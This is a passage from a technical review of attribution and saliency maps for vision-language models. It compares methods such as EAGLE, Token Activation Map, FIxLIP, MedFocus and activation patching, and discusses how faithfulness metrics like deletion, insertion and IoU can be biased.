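| LLaVA-1.5-7B | EAGLE | 0.640 | 0.205 | 77.9 | 283.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Token Activation Map | 0.577 | 0.317 | 40.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 73.8 | 435.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Token Activation Map | 0.632 | 0.352 | 46.5 | 4.6 |
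| InternVL3.5-4B | EAGLE | 0.862 | 0.171 | 77.6 | 377.3 |

EAGLE should do well on insertion and deletion because the two terms of $F$ are nearly the same as those two metrics. The peak results are more independent evidence, and the gap there is large. The LLaVA rows need some caution because their peak results are all multiples of 1/77, which suggests they probably come from only 77 words.

EAGLE also measures how much a word depends on the image. It tracks the word's probability as the regions appear in order and adds up how far that probability rises above its lowest point. Chen and colleagues prefer this to comparing the full image with a blank one, because the probability may rise and then fall again, leaving little difference between the blank and full images.

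The map can still show equally important patches at different brightnesses. EAGLE's published algorithm gives the first region the highest brightness and each later region the previous one's brightness minus the change in $F$ that it caused. In the redundant case, EAGLE picks A first (or B, since they tie), which raises $F$ from 0 to 1. Adding B raises $F$ to 2, so B is one step darker than A. An irrelevant patch C comes last and doesn't change $F$, so it is as bright as B. The ranking is correct, but the heat map has a gap at B even though B matters as much as A.

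Each of the 64 regions covers an average of nine LLaVA tokens, which is more than a typical cluster of noise in a logit-lens map. EAGLE's map is therefore too coarse to show speckle, whether or not the speckle reflects something real in the model. Increasing the number of regions from 50 to 64 didn't clearly help, since it raised insertion from 0.690 to 0.701 but made deletion slightly worse (0.451 to 0.460).

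### Scoring pairs

Another option is to keep the individual patches and add a score for each pair. For A and B, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$$

This value is −1 when the patches are redundant and +1 when they are complementary, so it distinguishes two cases that Shapley values do not. For InternVL's two sets of tokens, the value calculated from the classification results is −34.0 points.

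Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, estimate such scores for CLIP and its relative SigLIP. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of image patches and caption words, records how similar the model finds what remains, and fits

$$\hat{v}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

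where $M$ is the set of visible patches and words. In the redundant example, the fit gives $e_A = e_B = 1$ and $e_{AB} = -1$. In the complementary one, only $e_{AB}$ differs from zero, at +1. Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but give equal weight to every combination of the other patches. The weighted version lets the researchers keep, say, 70 per cent of the input visible on average, so that fewer test images are unrecognisable.

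Scoring pairs of patches and words is practical for CLIP because it encodes images and text separately. FIxLIP can encode 1,448 masked images and 1,448 masked captions, then compare every image with every caption to get about 2.1 million similarity scores, the number Baniecki and colleagues used. A generative model can't reuse encodings this way because it has to process each image and text together. LLaVA's 576 visual tokens would also form 165,600 pairs. Even for a CLIP model with 196 patches, FIxLIP by default keeps only the 72 patches and words with the highest individual scores before it scores pairs. If many patches are redundant, their individual scores may be too low for them to be kept.

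In one test, Baniecki and colleagues joined four photos into one image and checked whether each method linked the words in the caption to the right photos. When the caption named four objects, FIxLIP scored 0.85 and Shapley values scored 0.37. This shows the benefit of linking words to patches, but not of modelling redundancy between patches. Shapley values give only one map for the whole caption, whereas generative models already have a separate map for each word.

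*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) scores only pairs of one word and one patch. The method starts from the same four-term difference as $I_{AB}$, but replaces A and B with the image and the caption, and uses a black image and an empty caption as the blanks. It then splits the result among all word–patch pairs, using gradients at 50 steps between the blank and the real input for each encoder. On the four-photo test, this method did even better than FIxLIP (0.92). But it doesn't score pairs of patches, so it can't represent redundancy within the image.

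When Moeller and colleagues' method was applied to OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, the highest-scoring patch for an object's name fell inside the object's box 79.0 per cent of the time. Multiplying CLIP's final patch and word vectors, the closest counterpart to the logit lens, achieved 21.4 per cent. Moeller and colleagues apply their method to a late layer, so a patch's score may reflect context from other patches, as with the logit lens.

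### Cutting tokens along outlines

Grouping can also happen before the image enters the model. *Superpixel Tokenization for Vision Transformers* (2024) points out that a square patch can contain two things, such as an eye and the fur around it. Tokens that follow superpixel boundaries should mix fewer things.

*A Spitting Image* (Aasan, Kolbjørnsen et al., 2024) presents an image classifier that uses superpixels as tokens instead of square patches. The algorithm starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges each region with its most similar neighbour. After four rounds, a 256×256-pixel image has about 256 regions, as many as with 16×16-pixel patches. Each token encodes its region's colours, shape, position and texture. The superpixel determines only which pixels a token initially represents, because attention then mixes information between tokens.

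The researchers compared attention-based maps with LIME, a method that hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the results. With superpixel tokens, removing the attention map's top-ranked regions lowered the model's confidence more than removing LIME's. The attention map did worse than LIME with square patches, and also in a control model with random irregular tokens. This suggests that the benefit comes from following the image's content and not just from avoiding squares.

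The advantage over LIME is statistically significant but small. The test statistic was 6.54 with nearly 50,000 degrees of freedom. If the test compared the methods image by image, the advantage would be about 0.03 standard deviations. On the reverse test, which keeps only the most important regions, the superpixel model came closer to LIME than the square-patch model did but didn't beat it.

Superpixel tokens require no extra runs to make a map, and the model processed images only 11 to 13 per cent more slowly in training. But they require training a new model, so they can't explain an existing one such as LLaVA. Two papers bring the idea closer to vision-language models. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) trains an encoder on captions with 196 superpixels per image, and reports that its superpixels preserve the outlines of thin objects such as a broom. *A More Word-like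 Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) keeps the square patches and clusters their vectors after the encoder, learning the clusters only from how well the language model predicts text.

### Whose outline is it?

The main objection to all of these groupings is that the tidy shape comes from the segmenter, not from the vision-language model. Suppose a bus covers 96 tokens and the model recognises it only from a destination sign that covers six. PixelSHAP gives the whole bus a high score and colours all 96 cells, so its IoU is 1.00. A map that showed only the sign would be more faithful, but its IoU would be 0.06.

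Models rely on parts of objects and on backgrounds. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" to a patch with the printed word "dollar". Moeller and colleagues examined about 200 cases per model in which most of the positive scores for an object fell outside its bounding box. In about half of them, the object was in a typical setting, such as a bathroom or baseball field, and the model apparently had trouble separating it from its usual surroundings. If a segmenter outlines only objects, the background gets no score.

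Goldshmidt replies that segmentation quality is a "configuration choice rather than a limitation", since users can choose a segmenter made for traffic scenes or anatomy. This helps when the outlines are poor, but even a perfect outline of the bus would hide the sign.

EAGLE handles this better because its superpixels cover the whole photo and are usually smaller than objects. When InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork, EAGLE traced the error to the head of the fork, and the model recognised the spoon after the researchers removed that part. But EAGLE's regions also follow edges in the picture, so its maps will look tidy even if the model relies on scattered evidence.

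A method can even build compactness into the features it studies. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* trains a network to extract features from Qwen and penalises those that spread over many regions. On one dataset, the average share of patches on which a feature was active fell from 0.688 to 0.120. This drop shows that the penalty worked, but it doesn't show that the evidence Qwen itself uses is compact.

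The group scores can still be sound. If hiding the bus changes the answer, the model depended on something inside the outline, regardless of who drew it. But this doesn't show that every cell inside mattered. Splitting the group would test that. If the answer changes only when both halves of the bus are hidden, the halves are redundant and it is fair to colour both. If hiding the half with the sign changes the answer and hiding the other half does not, the map should shrink to the half with the sign, which the researcher can split again.

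## Is a smoother map a more faithful one?

Researchers have mostly judged repairs to fragmented maps by their overlap with object outlines, which favors a solid blob even if the model relied on only a small part of the object. Tests that change the image and measure the effect on the answer come closer to measuring faithfulness. Some smoother maps score better on these tests than the plain logit readout does. But smoothing can also make a map less faithful, and the tests have their own biases.

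### Keeping the sentence fixed

Li and colleagues reject such tests for generative models because the sentence changes with the image. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the original text fixed. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues generate one response per question with Qwen3-VL-8B and use it to test every attribution method, and *Saliency-R1* (2026) rescores the original output of Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

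However, the fixed words can also make the target word more probable. If a caption begins "a herd of", "cows" may stay probable even with every cow hidden, and the drop will then be small however good the map is. Comparisons between maps for the same word are still fair, but a small drop doesn't show that a map is wrong. Yuan and colleagues partly account for the text's influence by also running a version of the test that ranks the input's image and text tokens together.

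Liang and colleagues tested words that name objects in COCO photos. The table shows the change in the target word's log-probability after deleting or restoring the top 10 or 30 per cent of pixels. Higher is better in every column. The "repaired map" combines multi-scale aggregation, context subtraction and the rank filter.

| Model | Map | Obj-IoU | Deletion, 10% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 10% | Insertion, 30% |
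|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Plain readout | 21.23 | 0.871 | 1.964 | 1.786 | 2.736 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Token Activation Map | 27.37 | 0.942 | 2.182 | 2.000 | 2.792 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Repaired map | 29.35 | 1.205 | 2.403 | 2.209 | 2.825 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Plain readout | 14.59 | 0.123 | 0.480 | 1.224 | 2.914 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Token Activation Map | 19.98 | 1.067 | 2.023 | 2.787 | 3.658 |
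| InternVL2.5-8B | Repaired map | 32.16 | 1.242 | 2.273 | 3.023 | 3.709 |

On Qwen, deleting the 10 per cent of pixels that the repaired map ranks highest typically cuts the word's probability to about 30 per cent of its original value, compared with 39 per cent for the Token Activation Map. Deleting the top 30 per cent cuts it to 9 and 11 per cent respectively. The repaired map also came first on the other two models tested, InternVL2.5-2B and InternVL3-2B.

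The three maps rank in the same order on overlap and on faithfulness, but the size of a gain in overlap is a poor guide to the size of the gain in faithfulness. On InternVL2.5-8B, the step from the plain readout to the Token Activation Map added 5 points of Obj-IoU and 0.94 to the 10 per cent deletion score. The step to the repaired map added 12 points of Obj-IoU but only 0.18 to the deletion score. On Qwen, the first step instead brought the larger gain in Obj-IoU (6 points, against 2 for the second) and the smaller gain in the deletion score (0.07, against 0.26).

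These results also don't show how much smoothing contributed. Liang and colleagues measured overlap for each part of their method separately, but not deletion, so the deletion gains could come from the averaging, the subtraction or both.

### Does deletion favour solid regions?

A smooth map tends to delete one solid region, while a speckled map deletes scattered patches. This could affect the score even if both maps choose equally important patches. Suppose a bus covers eight cells in four neighbouring pairs, and the two cells in each pair show the same thing. Each pair adds 1 to the log-probability of "bus" as long as at least one of its cells is visible. All eight cells matter equally, so no ranking of them is better than any other. But the results depend on which four cells a map ranks highest:

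| Top four cells | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Two whole pairs (solid) | 2 | 2 |
| One cell from each pair (scattered) | 0 | 4 |

When neighbouring cells are redundant, the solid map does better on deletion and the scattered map does better on insertion. If the model needs both cells of a pair, the reverse is true, and the scattered map scores 4 on deletion and 0 on insertion.

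If neighbours are mostly redundant, a map that won only because of its shape should win on deletion and lose on insertion. The repaired map won on both. At the 10 per cent mark, its lead over the Token Activation Map was 28 per cent on deletion and 10 per cent on insertion for Qwen, and 16 per cent and 8 per cent for InternVL2.5-8B. A bonus for solid shapes would produce a larger lead on deletion, but insertion scores may also be closer together because they are nearer their ceiling.

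Real images complicate the example. A photo with scattered holes contains many artificial edges, which may affect the model's output for reasons unrelated to the missing content. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) warns that such unfamiliar images can make poor maps appear better than good ones. Liang and colleagues limit the problem by focusing on small deletions, for which the change in score should be roughly proportional to the gradient. But deleting 10 per cent of an image can completely hide many COCO objects, so these deletions do not always have a small effect on the model.

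Other studies have found biases in both directions. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), a method that intervenes on whole regions did best on deletion, but a gradient method did best on insertion, which tended to favour broader maps. The paper therefore avoids ranking methods by insertion alone. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a study of text models, reports that dense maps are at a disadvantage because a little noise can easily reorder similar scores. Smoothing also makes scores more similar, so it could have the same effect. *EvalAttAI* (2023) found that maps that did well on deletion did badly on insertion, and vice versa.

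None of these studies compares solid and scattered deletions of the same object. A simple control would hide half of the bus's patches, once as a solid block and once scattered at random, without using any attribution map. The average difference in score over many choices of block would show how much the score depends on the shape of the hidden region.

### Smoothing can help or harm

Smoothing sometimes improves attribution maps for image classifiers. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) used grids of several images and checked whether the map for a class stayed in the right cell. Gaussian smoothing clearly improved the results for Integrated Gradients and for a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The gains were largest in networks without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training.

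The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), connects this improvement to small effective receptive fields. In the networks it studied, the products of pixels and gradients add up to the model's output, apart from some constant terms. If two neighbouring pixels contribute +5 and −4, their combined effect is +1, and smoothing shows that sum instead of two strong opposing dots. This reasoning doesn't apply to the logit lens, because its scores don't add up to the model's output.

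Smoothing improved the maps' results on the ordinary grid but made them less faithful at the borders between cells. In a stricter test called DiFull, the network processes the cells separately, so only one of them can affect the class score. Smoothed maps did somewhat worse on this test because attribution leaked into neighbouring cells.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) compared three ways of producing smoother maps from inside a classifier. On ImageNet models, the first raised the insertion score by 2.14 per cent. The second raised it by 0.84 per cent but made the deletion score 16.2 per cent worse. The third lowered insertion by 7.02 per cent and made deletion 44.2 per cent worse. So, depending on the method, smoothing a map can leave its faithfulness almost unchanged or make it much worse.

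Researchers sometimes smooth maps to suit the evaluation. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) blurs its maps before scoring them, to reduce the penalty for activation just outside the correct brain region, and enlarges the target regions by 2 millimetres. This is reasonable if the borders are uncertain, but a better score after blurring is weak evidence of what the model used.

### Finding one known patch

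Another way to test a map is to put the evidence in a known place. Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, created images in which only one patch mattered. They sized the images to each model's grid so that this patch filled exactly one cell, although words too long to read in one cell could span several.

The test had four levels. The first used one special patch, colored black, on a white page, and the second added a word to that patch. The third filled all the other patches with a different word, and the fourth filled them with meaningless placeholder text. The main score was how often the brightest cell of the map fell on the special patch.

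The maps came from ColPali and ColQwen, which find document pages that match a text query, and from Gemma 3, which had no training for document retrieval. Each map shows how similar the vector of a query word is to the vector of each patch, much like a logit-lens map. ColPali calculates how well page $d$ matches query $q$ as

$$LI(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j \; \langle E_q(i), E_d(j) \rangle$$

where $E_q(i)$ is the vector of query word $i$ and $E_d(j)$ the vector of patch $j$. Each word contributes only its similarity to the best-matching patch.

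The maps were unreliable on the simplest images. ColPali's brightest cell never fell on the black patch, although the patch usually ranked near the top. ColQwen's accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the patch's position. Accuracy rose as the images became more like real documents. When the distracting words were related in meaning to the target, the special patch fell in the ranking by 3 per cent of the grid for ColPali and 9 per cent for ColQwen, but rose by 14 per cent for Gemma.

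Smoothing would have made some of these maps worse. The rank Gaussian filter nearly erases isolated peaks, even when the peak is a single, correctly identified patch. Smoothing also wouldn't have removed ColPali's most noticeable artefact, an O-shaped group of patches near the bottom left corner that behaved differently from the rest of the grid. The group forms a coherent shape but has nothing to do with the query. Zimmermann and Boussard traced it to the model's vision encoder.

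A wrong peak in ColPali's map for a word is still partly faithful. The brightest patch is, by definition, the one whose vector determined that word's contribution to the match, but that vector may contain information from elsewhere in the image.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from a vision transformer trained to count. The model counted two objects in an image of A and B, and one in an image of A alone. Copying A's middle-layer vectors from the one-object image into the run with both objects changed the answer from two to one. A looked the same in both images, so its vectors must have carried information about whether B was present. A map faithful to the model's internal vectors would highlight A, while one faithful to the pixels would also have to highlight B.

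### Chest X-rays with checked evidence

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, checked that a model depended on a region before using that region to judge maps. They took X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around medical findings, and asked six vision-language models whether each finding was present. They kept a case only if it passed three checks:

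1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the box.
3. Its answer stayed the same when the editor changed the area outside the box.

This left 3,940 cases across the six models, 1,880 with direct yes-or-no answers and the rest with step-by-step reasoning. Few answers were both correct and dependent on the box. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B in direct mode, the share was only 2.3 per cent of cases. Some of the others may have failed because the edits were imperfect, but the figure shows why overlap with an expert's box is weak evidence of faithfulness without such checks.

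Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing methods, though not the logit lens or the Token Activation Map. They converted each map into a box and compared it with the expert's box. The table gives results for direct answers on the three datasets. Precision is the share of the predicted box that lies inside the expert's box, and recall is the share of the expert's box that the predicted box covers.

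| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDR-CXR | IoU, PadChest-GR | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.70 | 0.70 | 2.77 | 12.70 | 3.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.71 | 9.38 | 13.06 | 46.39 | 13.45 |
| Occlusion (hiding regions) | 22.16 | 13.62 | 20.56 | 60.25 | 36.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.47 | 8.53 | 20.33 | 44.81 | 80.62 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 7.73 | 22.73 | 39.25 | 99.90 |
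| MedFocus (new method) | 54.28 | 14.86 | 33.02 | 64.65 | 80.06 |

Gradient-weighted attention had the highest IoU of the existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. But its recall was almost 100 per cent and its precision was nearly equal to its IoU, which we would expect if its boxes covered almost the whole X-ray. Marking nearly everything therefore seems to have produced a higher IoU on these two datasets than the more selective existing methods did.

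If the expert's box covers about 39 per cent of an ImaGenome X-ray, a box placed at random would have a precision of about 39 per cent, which gives a rough baseline. Occlusion reached 60 per cent, so it found relevant areas more often than chance but covered only part of the expert's box. Attention rollout scored 13 per cent, so it mostly pointed to the wrong place. Xiong and colleagues conclude that no existing method reliably finds the evidence. This is fair for rollout but less certain for occlusion, because the checks don't show that the model used the whole box. If it used only one corner, a map of that corner would be faithful and still have a low IoU.

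The threshold for turning a map into a box also had a large effect. Xiong and colleagues tuned it on separate cases, which produced larger boxes from the same maps. The average IoU of Integrated Gradients rose from 13.24 to 26.40, and its recall rose from 21.62 to 75.53.

The new method, MedFocus, hides whole anatomical regions. It first locates 11 structures, such as the heart and each lung, by matching the X-ray to a normal one with known outlines, and a segmentation model refines the result. It then blacks out a box around each structure, and around some combinations such as both lungs, and measures

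$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\big(0,\; \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original X-ray, $\tilde{x}_c$ is the version with structure $c$ hidden, and $y_t$ is word $t$ of the original answer. As in Liang and colleagues' test, the earlier words stay fixed. MedFocus returns the box with the largest drop, or the entire image if hiding a structure never reduces the answer's probability by more than a quarter.

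MedFocus had the best IoU on all three datasets, but its lead over the next best method ranged from 15 points on ImaGenome to 1.2 on VinDR-CXR. Its list of structures comes from ImaGenome, which may help it there. It also outputs boxes around anatomy, and the correct answers are boxes too, so the comparison favours it over methods that produce irregular maps. In a separate test, hiding the region MedFocus chose lowered the answer's probability far more than hiding another region of the same size. This is more direct evidence of faithfulness because it shows that the region mattered to the model, though it doesn't show which part of the region did.

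### Testing patches inside the network

Patch scores can also locate objects well without a list of regions. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, test each patch by moving its internal vectors into a blank image:

1. Run a classifier on the photo and on a blank white image, and save the vectors from every layer.
2. Choose a patch and its eight neighbours.
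3. Copy their vectors from the photo into the blank image's run, in the first two thirds of the layers.
4. Finish the run and record the score for the target class.
5. Repeat for every patch to build the map.

This measures how much support for "cat" the copied vectors can provide without the rest of the photo. It differs from pasting the patch's pixels into a blank image, because the vectors already contain context from the original photo.

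With CLIP, the method's map peaked on the object in 74.22 per cent of images, against 56.25 per cent for the best rival. Its deletion score was 34.35 against 44.27 (this is the average class score as the top patches are removed, so lower is better), and insertion was practically tied. With DINOv2, however, the map peaked on the object in 41.41 per cent of images, against 45.31 per cent for the best rival. These four percentages are multiples of 1/128, so they probably come from 128 images, and the DINOv2 gap would be five images.

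The version of the new method that copied one patch at a time did worst, so the researchers chose a three-by-three block. The method's success therefore doesn't show that single patches are enough. Neighbouring blocks share six of their nine patches, and some of the maps' smoothness comes from this overlap. Copying a block still differs from blurring a finished map, which only averages nine separate scores. If a word needs two patches together, each may score zero alone, and averaging those scores still gives zero. Copying the two patches together gives the classifier a chance to combine them.

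Results also depended on which layers the researchers copied vectors from. They were best with the early and middle layers, and got worse when the last ones were included. Similarly, patches on an object in CLIP attended mostly to each other up to the middle layers and more to the background in later ones. This may be a problem for logit-lens maps made from the last layer, but Izadi and colleagues tested only classifiers and left generative vision-language models for future work.

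### When the model relies on scattered patches

The scatter might reflect how the model works, rather than being a fault in the map as assumed so far. *SPD-Faith Bench* gives an example in which the map for "cake" was concentrated on a real cake, but the map for "purple" was scattered when a model wrongly described a bus as purple. It takes the scatter as proof that the word came from language habits instead of the image, but a logit-lens map can't prove what the model used to write the word. Still, if scattered maps turn out to be common for invented details, smoothing would hide a useful warning.

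In *Beyond Dominant Patches*, Samin, Rahman and colleagues (2026) argue that the model itself concentrates too much on a few patches. They define a patch's "spatial credit" as the length of its vector multiplied by the size of the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to that vector. They calculate the entropy of this credit across patches, which is low when a few patches hold most of it. Across seven models, lower entropy was associated with more hallucination (average correlation −0.65).

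Their remedy changes the model's internal vectors while it runs. It finds the 32 patches that receive the most attention, ignoring those on the image's border. In the model's early layers, it divides each of these patches' vectors by 1.1 and adds a tenth of the original vector to each of the eight neighbouring patches' vectors. On the hardest part of POPE, which asks about objects that are likely but absent, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of wrong "yes" answers fell from 18.8 to 13.1 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 80.9 to 86.5 per cent. POPE has equal numbers of present and absent objects, so fewer wrong "yes" answers explain only about half of the rise in accuracy, and the model must also have recognised more of the objects that were there.

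The controls give some idea of why it works:

| Change to the vectors | Model | Wrong "yes" answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread from the 32 most attended patches | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.8 | 13.1 |
| Spread from 32 random patches | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.8 | 16.0 |
| Spread from the 32 most attended patches | Chameleon-7B | 19.5 | 13.5 |
| Enlarge all visual vectors equally | Chameleon-7B | 19.5 | 17.2 |
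| Add random noise | Chameleon-7B | 19.5 | 25.5 |

Spreading from random patches achieved about half the improvement on LLaVA, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the dominant patches. Random noise raised the entropy but made hallucination worse, so spreading credit more evenly isn't enough by itself. In their abstract, Samin and colleagues call concentrated credit a root cause of hallucination, but they later acknowledge that the link with entropy is correlational. Their results show that sharing information between neighbouring patches can reduce errors, but they don't establish that concentration caused those errors.

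The results provide even less evidence about fragmented maps. The entropy of the credit doesn't depend on where the patches are, so a solid block and scattered patches can have the same entropy. Samin and colleagues also don't compare attribution maps before and after the change. The maps might well look smoother afterwards, since each dominant patch passes part of its vector to its neighbours. But they would explain the altered model, and the original model could still have relied on the scattered patches in its own map.
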